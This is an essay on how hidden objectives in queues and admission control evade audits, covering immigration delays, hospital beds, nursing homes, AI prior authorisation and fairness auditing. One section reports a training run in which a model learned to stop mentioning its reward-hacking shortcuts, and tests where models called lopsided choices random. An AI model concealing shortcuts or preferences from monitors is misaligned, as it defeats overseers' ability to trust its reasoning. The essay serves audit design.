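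Delay does seem to have replaced refusal for one small group, people the government listed as known or suspected terrorists. Only the agency's director or deputy director could agree to approve them while the concern remained. USCIS approved 25 of them between 2013 and 2019 and denied 193. In a 2015 internal email, someone at USCIS wrote that such people "cannot be approved", and gave this as the reason some cases had been open for more than three years. Officers also needed to cite a legal ground to deny an application. When they had none, they could neither approve nor deny it, so it stayed open.

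Delay also had a legal use. An applicant can go to court if USCIS has not decided within 120 days of the interview. Official guidance strongly encouraged officers to identify possible grounds for denial before scheduling the interview, and a training document warned them to "be careful of starting a clock". Postponing the interview gave officers time to finish their checks, but it also kept applicants from using their main legal remedy.

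Some of the waiting served no evident purpose. After the lawsuit began in early 2017, USCIS identified a large number of CARRP cases that were ready for a decision and decided 6,000 of them. Abdiqafar Wagafe, the lead plaintiff, had applied in November 2013. USCIS took no action until February 2017, when it interviewed and approved him on the same day. These cases come closest to starvation in the queueing sense, because they needed only an officer's attention.

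The court ruled CARRP arbitrary and capricious, partly because USCIS had never considered its duty to decide applications within a reasonable time. The policy required officers to finish in a "reasonable amount of time" but set no specific limit. The court rejected the claim that USCIS had unreasonably delayed the whole group, because some long delays could be lawful and each would have to be examined separately.

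The court also rejected a claim of discrimination. USCIS had flagged 1.46% of citizenship applications from people from Muslim-majority countries and 0.12% of those from everyone else. Flagged applications from both groups succeeded at about the same rate and took about the same time. The disparity arose when USCIS decided whom to flag, so comparing waits among flagged applications alone would not have shown it. To prove discrimination, the plaintiffs had to show that the agency acted "at least in part because of, not merely in spite of" the effect on a group.

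That legal test also helps in judging whether delay was the objective. Officers postponed interviews at least partly because doing so delayed the 120-day clock, so they were using delay as a means to an end. The same was probably true for people on the terrorist list. For most applicants, the evidence fits an agency that wanted thorough checks and accepted the delay despite its drawbacks. The ACLU, which helped represent the plaintiffs, takes a harsher view in its statement *Court Rules Cruel Immigration Policy is Unlawful*, saying that USCIS used CARRP "to delay and deny" applications. Nothing in the ruling suggests that USCIS wanted delay for its own sake.

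The case ended in a settlement, which the court approved in July 2026. The *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026) gives USCIS seven months, until early February 2027, to rescind CARRP. USCIS can still adopt another security vetting policy, and the settlement terms described in the order set no time limit for decisions under that policy.

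## Admission control and those who never join the queue

USCIS left some applications pending because it could neither approve nor refuse them. Many other allocators can refuse. A ward can turn a patient away, a busy website can reject a request, and an insurer can decline to pay for an operation. Anyone refused before joining the queue has no waiting time, so a record of waiting times leaves them out.

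### One limit, three aims

The simplest form of admission control is a limit on how many people may be in the system at once, including the one being served. *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (Naor, 1969) works out which limit is best for whom. In its model, customers arrive at random at a single server, see how many people are there, and decide whether to join. Each completed service is worth R to the customer, and each unit of time in the system costs them C. The server completes μ services per unit of time when busy.

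Suppose R is 10, C and μ are both 1, and 0.9 customers arrive per unit of time. A customer who finds i customers already in the system expects to spend i + 1 units of time there, including their own service. Joining is worthwhile if that is at most 10, so customers who decide for themselves join until there are 10 in the system.

That is too many for their common good, because nobody who joins takes account of the delay to people who arrive later. If pₙ is the share of time the system is at its limit n, and q is the average number of people in it, the total benefit per unit of time is

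P = λR(1 − pₙ) − Cq

In the long run, the share of time with i people present is proportional to 0.9ⁱ. With a limit of 4, the shares are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, each divided by their sum of 4.095. The share of time with 4 people present, p₄, is then 0.160, and the average number present, q, is 1.79. The total benefit is 0.9 × 10 × 0.840 − 1.79, or 5.77, and no other limit gives a higher total. With a limit of 5, a person who joins as the fifth expects to gain 5, but the extra delay to others lowers the total to 5.67.

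An operator can also control admission with an entrance fee. Someone who would be second in the system expects to lose time worth 2 and will pay up to 8 to join, while someone who would be third will pay only 7. A fee of 8 therefore limits the system to two people and earns the operator 5.05 per unit of time, more than any other limit would. A fee of 7 raises the limit to three but earns only 4.96.

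| Aim | Limit | Arrivals who do not join | Mean wait before service | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer's own interest | 10 | 5% | 3.6 | 4.57 |
| Total welfare | 4 | 16% | 1.4 | 5.77 |
| Operator's revenue | 2 | 30% | 0.5 | 5.38 |

In the last row, the operator keeps 5.05 of the 5.38.

All three rules admit a customer if fewer than n people are present, and they differ only in n. Anyone who knows the reward, the waiting cost and the two rates can therefore infer the operator's aim from n. A customer who is turned away can't infer it from the explanation "we're full", because that is true whatever the limit is.

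In practice, the reward is the hardest of these quantities to observe. If the service were worth 5 to each customer instead of 10, a limit of 2 would give the highest total welfare. An operator that wanted the revenue could therefore defend its limit by understating what the service is worth to customers.

Yechiali (1971) showed that a limit is still the best kind of rule under more general patterns of arrival, and the same is true with several servers. *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) adds that, when the number in the system exceeds the best limit, it makes no difference to total welfare which customer has to leave. This is unsurprising, because customers in the model are all alike, but it means that an allocator could keep to the best limit, choose whom to turn away by any preference, and still report the same total welfare.

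### Keeping the last bed for someone else

An allocator can favour one class, openly or secretly, by giving each class its own limit. Hospitals often have good reason to do something similar. *ICU Admission Control* (Kim, Chan and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 190,000 hospital stays at 15 hospitals, where doctors made the decisions. The researchers note that a busy intensive care unit may refuse patients who would benefit, either because it is full or because staff are holding free beds for sicker patients who may arrive later. They estimate that admission reduces bad outcomes by 30% to 75%, depending on the outcome, so refusal can do serious harm. Yet the specialists who drew up admission standards conceded that their criteria were "by necessity arbitrary".

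A hypothetical ward has five beds and no waiting list. Two class A patients and two class B patients arrive per day on average, at random times and with the same mix of need levels. Each patient stays one day on average, so each class would fill an average of two beds if the ward never refused anybody.

Let pₖ be the share of time that k beds are occupied. In the long run, the ward goes from k occupied beds to k + 1 exactly as often as it goes back. It goes up at a rate of 4 per day, the total arrival rate, and comes down at a rate of k + 1 per day, because each of the k + 1 patients leaves at a rate of one per day. Therefore

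4pₖ = (k + 1)pₖ₊₁

This gives p₁ = 4p₀, p₂ = 8p₀, p₃ = 10.67p₀, p₄ = 10.67p₀ and p₅ = 8.53p₀. The shares must add to 1, so p₀ is 1/42.87 and p₅ is 0.199. Patients arrive at random, so the ward is full for about 20% of arrivals from each class and refuses them.

If the allocator keeps the last free bed for class A, only A patients can take the ward from four occupied beds to five. The last equation then changes to 2p₄ = 5p₅, and p₅ falls to 4.27p₀. The probabilities now total 38.6p₀, so p₄ is 0.276 and p₅ is 0.111. The ward refuses 11% of A patients, because it turns them away only when it is full, and 39% of B patients, because it turns them away when four or five beds are occupied.

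The same method gives the results of milder and stronger versions:

| Policy | A patients refused | B patients refused | Average beds in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reservation | 20% | 20% | 3.2 |
| Last bed kept for A half the time | 16% | 29% | 3.1 |
| Last bed always kept for A | 11% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Last two beds always kept for A | 7% | 58% | 2.7 |

Every refusal of a B patient has a true reason, because the ward had only one bed left in 71% of cases and was full in the rest. A reviewer could confirm this from the bed count.

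The overall admission rates show how much more weight the allocator gives to class A. Reserving the last bed excludes 2.1 more B patients for each additional A patient admitted, because the bed often stays empty. Reserving a second bed excludes another 4.7 B patients for each further A patient admitted. Among these policies, always reserving exactly one bed makes sense only to someone who values admitting an A patient between 2.1 and 4.7 times as much as admitting a B patient. Because the two classes have the same needs, that weight is a hidden objective unless the ward declares it.

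A waiting-time audit of this ward would find no inequality, because no patient the ward admits has to wait. The weighted-sum check for idle capacity would also find nothing, because there is never a patient in the waiting room while the bed is empty.

### How refusals flatter waiting times

Refusing people also makes waiting times look better where there is a queue. In Naor's example, lowering the limit from 10 to 2 cuts the mean wait by 87%, because the limit excludes the people who would have waited longest. The server works no faster and completes fewer services.

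The figures become more misleading when the allocator refuses one class more readily than another. In the walk-in clinic with a load of 0.9, both classes wait 90 minutes on average under first come, first served. Suppose the receptionist starts sending B patients home whenever four or more patients are in the clinic, including the one with the clinician, but lets every A patient join. The clinician still sees patients in order of arrival.

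The receptionist now turns away 26% of B patients and no A patients. The mean wait falls to 23 minutes for class A and 14 minutes for class B. B patients seem to be favoured because they can join only when the queue is short. An auditor who had only the waiting times might report that the clinic favours class B, and a manager trying to close the gap might make admission even harder for B patients.

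People who join the queue and then leave can also distort the figures, but their arrival time is recorded. Those who see the queue and go elsewhere may never be recorded. *Estimation of service value parameters for a queue with unobserved balking* (2024) treats this problem mathematically.

### Refusal rates by class and occupancy

To find a preference at the door, an auditor needs to compare refusal rates between classes at the same need level and when the system was equally full. For each class, the auditor takes all the arrivals who found, say, four beds occupied, and works out what share of them the ward refused. In the ward that always keeps its last bed for class A, the result is stark:

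| Beds occupied on arrival | Share of time | A patients refused | B patients refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 61% | none | none |
| 4 | 28% | none | all |
| 5 | 11% | all | all |

Overall refusal rates can differ between classes even when a ward prefers neither. Suppose another ward refuses people only when it is full, which is 5% of the time by day and 30% by night. If 80% of class A patients come by day and 80% of class B patients come by night, the ward refuses 10% of class A and 25% of class B, even though it treats both classes identically at any given occupancy.

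Separating arrivals by occupancy also makes a real preference easier to detect. In a typical month, the ward that keeps its last bed for class A half the time would refuse about 17 of 60 B patients and 9 of 60 A patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But about 16 patients from each class would arrive when exactly one bed was free. The ward would refuse about eight of those B patients and none of those A patients, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

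In *Rationing by Race*, Singh and Venkataramani (2022) made this kind of comparison using deaths and waiting times instead of refusals. In 107,000 admissions to a large US health system, they found that deaths in hospital rose among Black patients, but not white patients, as hospitals neared capacity. Sicker Black patients waited longer than healthier white patients at almost every level of occupancy. This is evidence about hospital staff, not AI. An average over all levels of occupancy would have hidden how the gap in deaths depended on crowding.

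### Nursing homes that choose their residents

The comparison requires a list of refusals, which often doesn't exist. In *Picking Your Patients*, Gandhi (2018) found a way to detect selective admission without one. The study covers California nursing homes from 2004 to 2006. Some homes could buy software that projected each resident's cost and revenue, but managers decided whom to admit, so the study is evidence about people and their incentives.

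Those incentives were strong. Private patients paid 38% more per day than Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, paid 236% more than Medicaid, partly because it covered more intensive care. Half of all residents stayed for 25 days or less, but some stayed for years, so a long-term Medicaid resident could fill a bed that several better-paying patients might have used. The law restricted discrimination on these grounds, and nearly all homes had to accept Medicaid.

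Gandhi first considers a single home that wants to maximise its profit. For every number of occupied beds N, the home has a minimum profit below which it refuses an applicant:

minimum profit = V(N) − V(N + 1)

Here V is the value of the home's expected future profits, so the difference is what the home loses by having one fewer free bed. Gandhi proves that this minimum rises as the home fills up. A half-empty home admits almost anyone who covers their costs, while a nearly full one waits for someone more profitable.

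If nursing homes choose their residents for profit, the mix of people they admit should change as beds fill, and it did. New residents admitted on the average home's emptiest days were about 19% more likely to be on Medicaid than those admitted on its fullest days, and their expected stays were 36% longer.

The same home admits more Medicaid patients on quiet days, and Gandhi argues that patients' own choices don't explain this. Medicaid patients may care less about some aspects of quality, which could explain why they end up in different homes, but not why one home admits more of them when it is less full. The argument assumes that patients don't choose a home by how full it is that week, which Gandhi considers plausible because outsiders find it hard to tell how many beds are occupied. People have accused homes of falsely telling unwanted applicants that every bed was taken, so an auditor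 should get the occupancy from a separate count, not from the stated reason for refusal.

The test misses homes that always discriminate, because a home that turned away every Medicaid applicant, however many beds were free, would show no change with occupancy. Gandhi therefore built a statistical model of patients' preferences and homes' decisions, and used it to estimate that 19% of residents did not get into their first choice among homes with free beds. For people eligible for Medicaid who were likely to stay a very long time, the figure was nearly 50%. The refusals had to be estimated because the data contain only admissions.

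Regulators could easily have missed these refusals. In a federal investigation that Gandhi cites, 70% of the hospital staff who arrange nursing home places reported that homes refused people for financial reasons somewhat or very often. Fewer than 4% of Medicaid officials agreed. The hospital staff saw the refusals directly because they had to find another place for each person a home turned down.

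In Gandhi's simulations, forcing nursing homes to admit people in order of application helped long-stay Medicaid residents, partly by crowding some short-stay patients out of the homes they preferred. Adding 800 beds around San Diego, an 11% increase, benefited both groups.

### Prior authorisation with AI in the loop

Since January 2026, private companies have used AI to help decide which treatments Medicare will cover in six US states. The programme, called WISeR, applies to 13 services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask for approval in advance. According to a government letter in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), Medicare denies the claim if the company does not approve the request. If doctors do not ask in advance, their claims are reviewed before payment.

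The declared rule is Medicare's coverage criteria, but the companies have a financial interest in how strictly they apply them. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, reports that Medicare pays the companies for requests they deny, unless patients overturn the denials on appeal. Poor scores for accuracy and speed reduce their pay by only 5% to 10%. If all denials were worth the same, a company could offset a 10% cut with about 11% more denials that stand. The exception for appeals also gives it a reason to concentrate denials on patients who are unlikely to appeal. The released records do not establish that any company has acted on either incentive.

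According to EFF, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures showing that the companies' counterpart in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90%, but they cover a different mix of treatments, and one would expect more denials in a programme aimed at wasteful ones. A better test would give a sample of the same requests to the regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews and not for savings.

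It is also unclear how much of this the AI causes. Medicare requires a clinician to review every denial. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* reports an engineer's claim that government staff make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no part. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* reports that in January, Medicare and one of the companies declined to explain the logic of the company's algorithm. The case is therefore evidence about an admission system that includes AI, not about an AI with its own goal.

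EFF found that Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told Medicare a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve all requests until it was ready. Its early approval rate would therefore not measure how strictly it applied the criteria.

The screening also changed the order in which hospitals treated people. *Snapshot Report*, from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, an opponent of the programme, uses a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. Procedures that used to take about two weeks to arrange were taking four to eight weeks to get approved, and the hospitals reported that care was increasingly "sequenced based on authorization timing rather than clinical need". A hospital could follow its declared rule and still treat a less urgent patient first, because the more urgent one was waiting for a company's decision.

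Measuring these delays only up to the decision can undercount them. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes a letter in which Medicare told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit for a decision was three days. The company said it had since fixed most of the causes. Hanson notes that Medicare's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

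In a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a group of lawmakers asked for much of the data an audit would need. They requested, for each state, the distribution of times from submission to decision and from decision to the tracking number that doctors receive. They also asked how many requests the companies approved, denied and dismissed. Dismissals matter because a company could lower its denial rate by dismissing requests instead of denying them. To test for a preference between classes, an auditor would also need these counts by class of patient and type of treatment. WISeR has no fixed number of places, so the auditor would use the company's backlog instead of occupancy. If denials rose with the backlog for only one class, the company would need to explain why.

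Even good records of refusals would be hard to compare over time. According to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026), providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% became eligible for a year's exemption from the process from June 2026. Suppose half of all requests come from providers with a 90% approval rate and half from providers with a 50% rate, for an overall rate of 70%. Once the first group is exempt, the recorded approval rate drops to 50%, even if the company treats the remaining requests as before. An auditor would have to leave the exempt providers out of both periods to see whether the company had become stricter.

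## Why audits of single decisions miss a hidden objective

Comparing refusals at each level of occupancy, or denials at each size of backlog, requires records of the whole system. Most reviews are narrower and judge each decision separately. For example, a medical director reads twenty case files, or a regulator tests whether a scoring program treats men and women alike. These audits catch many faults, but they are badly suited to finding a hidden objective in a queue.

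### What the auditor looks at

The oldest method is to read the case file and the stated reason. This catches obvious breaches, such as a sprained wrist being treated before a suspected stroke, and reasons that cite facts missing from the file.

In a paired test, the auditor submits two cases that differ in one attribute and compares the results. Social scientists have long done this with fictitious job applicants, and the emergency-department comparisons at UT Southwestern were paired tests of language models.

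An auditor can also compare rates of favourable outcomes between groups, as New York City requires for automated hiring tools. This pools many decisions, but it still judges each one only by its outcome for the person concerned. It also works poorly for queues, because nearly everyone is served eventually. If being seen counts as a favourable outcome, a clinic that always takes class A first but eventually sees everyone has a rate of 100% for both classes. The auditor could count only patients seen within an hour, but that is already a rough waiting-time audit.

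### A counterfactual test of hiring software

A recent version of the paired test comes from Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. The auditor first divides what the software knows about an applicant into merit features, such as education, and protected attributes with their close proxies. The software scores the applicant. The auditor then sets the protected attributes to the values of the privileged group, leaves everything else alone, and has the software score the applicant again. The shift is

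Δ = s(x) − s(x′)

where s is the score, x is the real applicant and x′ is the altered one. If one score is above the threshold for advancing and the other is below it, the auditor flags the decision.

Barach tested this on models built for the purpose. One used US census records and treated a high income as equivalent to advancing. One applicant's score rose from 28.1, which meant rejection, to 66.3 after the change. The method attributed 9.8 points of the increase to sex, 7.2 to being over 40 and 4.5 to race, leaving about 17 of the 38 points unexplained. These figures come from a simplified linear copy of the model, which is probably why they don't add up to the full increase.

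Altering the protected attributes changed 8.0% of the decisions on the census data. Only 0.9% were rejections that would have become acceptances. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts found 55% of these applicants, while reviewing 5% chosen by group membership found 6%. An employer with a biased score and little time for review would learn a lot from checking the decisions with the largest shifts.

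Barach acknowledges that the test misses any proxy the auditor doesn't know to alter. Even after Barach corrected every flagged decision, women advanced at 45% of the rate for men, up from 8% but far below the 80% that US guidelines use as a warning threshold. Features classed as merit, such as education and working hours, still correlated with sex. Barach had no access to commercial hiring software, so the size of these effects elsewhere is unknown.

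The bigger problem for a queue is that the method needs a fixed threshold, because a shift changes an applicant's outcome only if it moves the score across that threshold. In a queue, the score a patient has to beat depends on who else is waiting, and it changes with every arrival. A patient with a score of 60 might be first in line at ten o'clock and sixth at noon. Lowering a score by two points would make no difference to most job applicants, but it moves this patient back whenever somebody else is less than two points behind. The auditor can't tell from one patient's file whether that happened.

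### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on per-decision audits of queues goes as follows:

1. The declared rule leaves the allocator some discretion, above all among cases of equal need.
2. An allocator can act on a preference without stepping outside that discretion.
3. The harm of each choice falls on people who are absent from its record.
4. When a preference is spread over many choices, the tilt in each is too small to see.

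If all four hold, every decision can pass review while one class waits much longer than another. But none of them holds everywhere, and the exceptions matter for audit design.

### Discretion among equals

A five-level triage scale produces many ties, and a declared rule as vague as "by clinical priority" lets the allocator choose how to break them. A hospital could remove this discretion by adding "then by order of arrival" to the rule. Every departure from that order would then be a breach, so the first premise would be false there, which is a good reason to add the clause. But to check compliance, the auditor needs the arrival times of everyone at the same level who was waiting when the decision was made, and a case file doesn't contain them.

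Some discretion would also move to assigning need levels. An allocator that can't choose between two level 3 patients can still class one of them as level 2. Reviewers can compare the level with the symptoms, but honest clinicians disagree about borderline cases. Most hospitals will also want to keep some room for judgement, since patients can get worse while they wait.

Software that gives each patient a score out of 100 can still leave patients effectively tied. Suppose two patients score 61.2 and 60.9, and the model's typical error is five points. The scores put the patients in order but give almost no evidence of who is sicker. Anything that adds half a point to one class of patients will decide many pairs like this one, and a reviewer will find both scores reasonable.

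### Preferences that never break the rule

An allocator might follow urgency strictly but always call the class A patient when an A and a B are equally urgent. An honest allocator could have made each of those decisions.

Paired tests are a serious answer to this. If class affects the score, two files that differ only in class will get different scores, and the operator can't defend the difference as clinical judgement. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a test of this kind by An and colleagues, who found systematic disparities across about 361,000 résumés with randomised identities. It also cites a method by Hartmann and colleagues that reaches a target level of accuracy with up to 40 times fewer queries than stratified sampling. When auditors can query a model freely and the preference affects the score it gives each case, discretion won't hide the preference for long.

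Software is easier to audit than people in this respect, because nobody can show a triage nurse the same patient twice. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) points out that a human decision-maker's motives can be extremely hard to establish, and that a firm often hires too few people into a given job for statistics to help.

Paired tests can still miss bias. The auditor has to alter the right attribute. At the appointment clinic that Samorani and colleagues studied, the racial gap arose through predicted attendance, so a test that changed only a patient's race would find nothing if race was not an input. The test also has to resemble real use. According to *AgentFairBench*, Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias prompts reduced hiring disparities in simplified tests but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. An operator could therefore pass a simplified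 test in good faith and still run a biased system.

The preference may also be outside the score. A scheduler can give one tier of customers a higher waiting cost, or favour class A only when the room is full. If an auditor submits two copies of a patient to an empty test queue, both will go straight in, so the test won't reveal the preference. The auditor could sensibly fill the queue with invented patients, but that would test how the queue behaves rather than a single decision.

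### The people outside the record

When a company rejects a job applicant, the decision is about the person it harms. Barach argues for auditing decisions one at a time partly for this reason, since candidates contest their own rejections. A patient in a queue has no comparable decision to contest, because the decisions that delay her are about other people.

If everyone at the walk-in clinic with a load of 0.9 has the same need level and class A always goes first, a class B patient waits 164 minutes on average, compared with 90 if patients are seen in order of arrival. While she waits, about seven class A patients arrive and go ahead of her, and at 10 minutes each they account for the whole difference. The clinic's files on those patients show that each needed a doctor, but don't mention her.

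Her file includes the times she arrived and went in, so a careful reviewer might notice the long wait. But she could have waited just as long on a crowded day in a clinic that took everyone in order, and the reviewer can't tell the two cases apart from her file alone.

The auditor could instead be shown everyone who was waiting at the moment of each call, and could then see the patient and ask why somebody else went first. This would work better, but only because the auditor would now be examining the queue, as in a waiting-time audit. Even then, the auditor could learn little from a single snapshot, because with eight people waiting and one clinician free, seven have to keep waiting whatever the allocator does.

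Audits of employers and lenders have a similar limitation. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), which draws lessons from the history of such audits, notes that they typically test single episodes, such as one job search or one credit application, so they can miss discrimination that builds up over time. In a queue, discrimination can build up within one afternoon, and again at the patient's next visit.

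### How many choices it takes to see a tilt

Suppose an allocator picks A 55% of the time when choosing between an A patient and a B patient of equal need. Seeing it pick A once is almost no evidence of a preference, because that multiplies the odds that the allocator is tilted rather than even-handed by only 1.1 (0.55 divided by 0.50).

To detect the tilt, an auditor has to count many such choices. If the auditor accepts a 5% risk of accusing an even-handed allocator and wants an 80% chance of catching this one, the number of comparisons needed is

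n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The 0.05 in the denominator is the difference between 55% and 50%. Because the result is squared, halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

The table also shows how each tilt would change waits in the walk-in clinic at a load of 0.9 if the allocator chose between any A patient and any B patient by a lottery with those odds.

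| Choices of A and B between equals | Comparisons needed | Gap in mean waits (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 29 | 74 |
| 60% and 40% | about 190 | 29 |
| 55% and 45% | about 780 | 15 |
| 52% and 48% | about 4,900 | 6 |

A tilt this hard to see can still matter, because its effect grows with load. At a load of 0.9, a 55–45 tilt produces a 15-minute gap, which is arguably tolerable. At 0.98, the same tilt produces a 94-minute gap, and detecting it still takes about 780 comparisons.

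An auditor can examine many decisions together. If anyone can query the software, asking it 780 paired questions may take less than an hour. Records of real decisions accumulate more slowly. If a clinic makes 40 decisions a day and a quarter of them are clear choices between an A and a B of equal need, the auditor needs 78 days of records to collect 780 such choices. Those records also have to include the patient whom the allocator did not choose.

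Pooling decisions helps only if the auditor counts how often the allocator chose each class. An auditor who reads 780 files and asks only whether each choice was defensible will answer yes every time and miss that the allocator favors one class.

Small samples also cause problems in studies of human employers. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) defines an employer as discriminating if its chances of calling back Black and white applicants differ. It notes that many discriminating employers probably treat all the fictitious applicants in an experiment alike, because they would have called none of them back whatever their race.

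An auditor needs to sample even more decisions when the law or the auditor tolerates some disparity. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) simulated an auditor who samples a model's decisions one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The models predicted whether people had high incomes, and the auditor tolerated a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women. When the true gap was about 17 points, the auditor needed around 200 queries on average and was right in every run. When it was about 9 points, the auditor needed around 2,400 on average, and between a quarter and a third of runs reached no verdict after as many as 4,000 queries. Access to the model's raw scores cut the average for the 9-point gap to about 700.

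They also ran a harder test that compared only men and women who actually had high incomes. This is closer to what a queue auditor does when comparing patients with the same level of need. It is a fairer comparison, but it leaves fewer cases to compare. In one of the two datasets, the true gaps were about 8 points, and 70% to 80% of the runs that used only the model's decisions ended without a verdict.

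### When the auditor has a backlog

Per-decision audits also take time, so decisions awaiting review form their own queue. In the simulation that compared one AI agent with nine, Arslan examined what happens when that queue gets too long.

The simulated patients arrived after a disaster and needed hospital beds. Each had a twin who had the same condition and story but differed in one attribute, such as nationality, religion or brand of phone. If the twins had different outcomes, Arslan counted the pair as biased. In half of the 192 episodes, a single agent assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other half, four agents assessed, three allocated and two audited. The episodes also varied the pattern of arrivals, the number of beds and whether the auditors could do one review per time step or as many as they needed.

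Bias was about equally common in both set-ups. It appeared in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%) with one agent and 70 of 1,152 (6.1%) with nine, a difference that could easily be chance. Self-review was nearly useless, as the single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions on every policy it was supposed to check, while separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on the policy.

With unlimited reviews, the auditors examined every biased outcome and caught 81.6% of them. With one review per step, they examined only 65.6%. They caught 85.7% of those, so their judgement had not measurably worsened, but they missed 43.8% of all biased outcomes, up from 18.4%.

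Arslan then had auditors start with decisions that denied a patient something or whose stated reason mentioned a protected attribute. With no extra capacity, coverage of biased outcomes rose from 65.6% to 91.7%. The share that the auditors caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance for that improvement. The percentages fit 32 biased pairs before the change and 24 after it. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to current models.

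The auditors in Arslan's study caught more than 80% of the biased outcomes they reviewed, which shows that a separate reviewer can find crude unequal treatment. It doesn't show that they would catch slight biases in the order of service, because in these cases one twin fared differently from the other. Arslan also doesn't report how often the auditors flagged pairs with equal outcomes, and auditors who flag many decisions will catch some biased ones by chance.

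Reviewing risky cases first could even make a hidden objective in a queue harder to find. An allocator that calls one patient before another hasn't denied anyone care, so if its stated reason is "clinical priority", the decision looks low-risk. Auditors then put it at the bottom of their list and may never reach it when they are overloaded. Reserving a few reviews for randomly chosen decisions would prevent that, but would leave fewer reviews for the obvious cases.

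### How far stated reasons can be trusted

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers gives an auditor a record of that reasoning, which no receptionist can provide. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If a model wrote "frequent visitor, probably not serious", the auditor would have the explanation for a pattern that might otherwise take months of records to find.

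OpenAI also warns that this advantage may be fragile, and Google has published an example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

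During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

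An auditor who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the reasoning remained useful, and an admission was still good evidence of a shortcut. But an auditor who found no admission could be much less confident than before that the model hadn't taken one.

These were training tasks, but a well-meaning hospital could make the same mistake with a triage queue. Suppose its triage model sometimes cites a patient's insurance, and the hospital retrains the model with a penalty for citing it. The model might stop using insurance, or it might only stop mentioning it. Reviewers who read the stated reasons would see the same improvement either way.

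A model's stated reasons can also omit a preference without any such training. In White Circle's tests, models often described lopsided choices as random. More documentation doesn't always solve the problem either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with full records of research projects did little better than chance at telling which ones a researcher had sabotaged.

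Google cites its accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An operator that wants to use its allocator's reasoning as evidence should not penalise it either, and should tell auditors about any training that did. Auditors can then treat an incriminating reason as a lead and check it against what the allocator did.

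## Audits that compare waiting times and overtaking

A waiting-time audit works the same way for a receptionist, a fixed program and a language model because, unlike a review of stated reasons, it doesn't require them to explain their decisions.

### From a list of times to a comparison

The auditor first compares patients at the same need level, such as level 3 patients from the east and level 3 patients from the west. Otherwise, a district with more heart attacks would seem to get better service. Need levels can change during a wait. If a nurse moves someone from level 4 to level 2 after an hour, the auditor should count that hour as waiting at level 4 and the rest as waiting at level 2.

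The next step is to compare whole distributions of waits, because equal means can hide very different treatment. Suppose every class A patient waits 90 minutes, while nine in ten class B patients wait 60 minutes and the tenth waits six hours. Both classes wait 90 minutes on average, and most B patients wait less than A patients. The difference appears in the upper percentiles, such as the 95th (the wait that 95% of patients stay within), which is 90 minutes for A and six hours for B.

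Calling the newest arrival first has a similar effect. In the walk-in clinic with a load of 0.9, it leaves the mean wait at 90 minutes but raises the standard deviation (how widely waits vary) from about 100 minutes to almost seven hours. An audit needs many patients to estimate high percentiles reliably, because in a class of 40 the 95th percentile depends on the two or three longest waits.

The auditor then groups patients by how many people were waiting when each arrived. If the allocator tends to pick one class first, the gap in waiting times between classes should grow as the waiting room fills and vanish when the room is empty. A five-minute gap that persists in an empty clinic must have another cause, such as slower registration for patients who need an interpreter.

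Overtaking counts reflect the system's choices more directly than waiting times do. A two-hour wait may only mean that the clinic was crowded, but there should be a reason when a later arrival with the same need level goes first. For each patient, the auditor counts how many later arrivals at the same level, and how many patients at a less urgent level, went ahead. Which group overtakes which matters more than the total, because a disorganised clinic also produces plenty of overtaking, but with A patients passing B patients about as often as the reverse.

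### A replay with six patients

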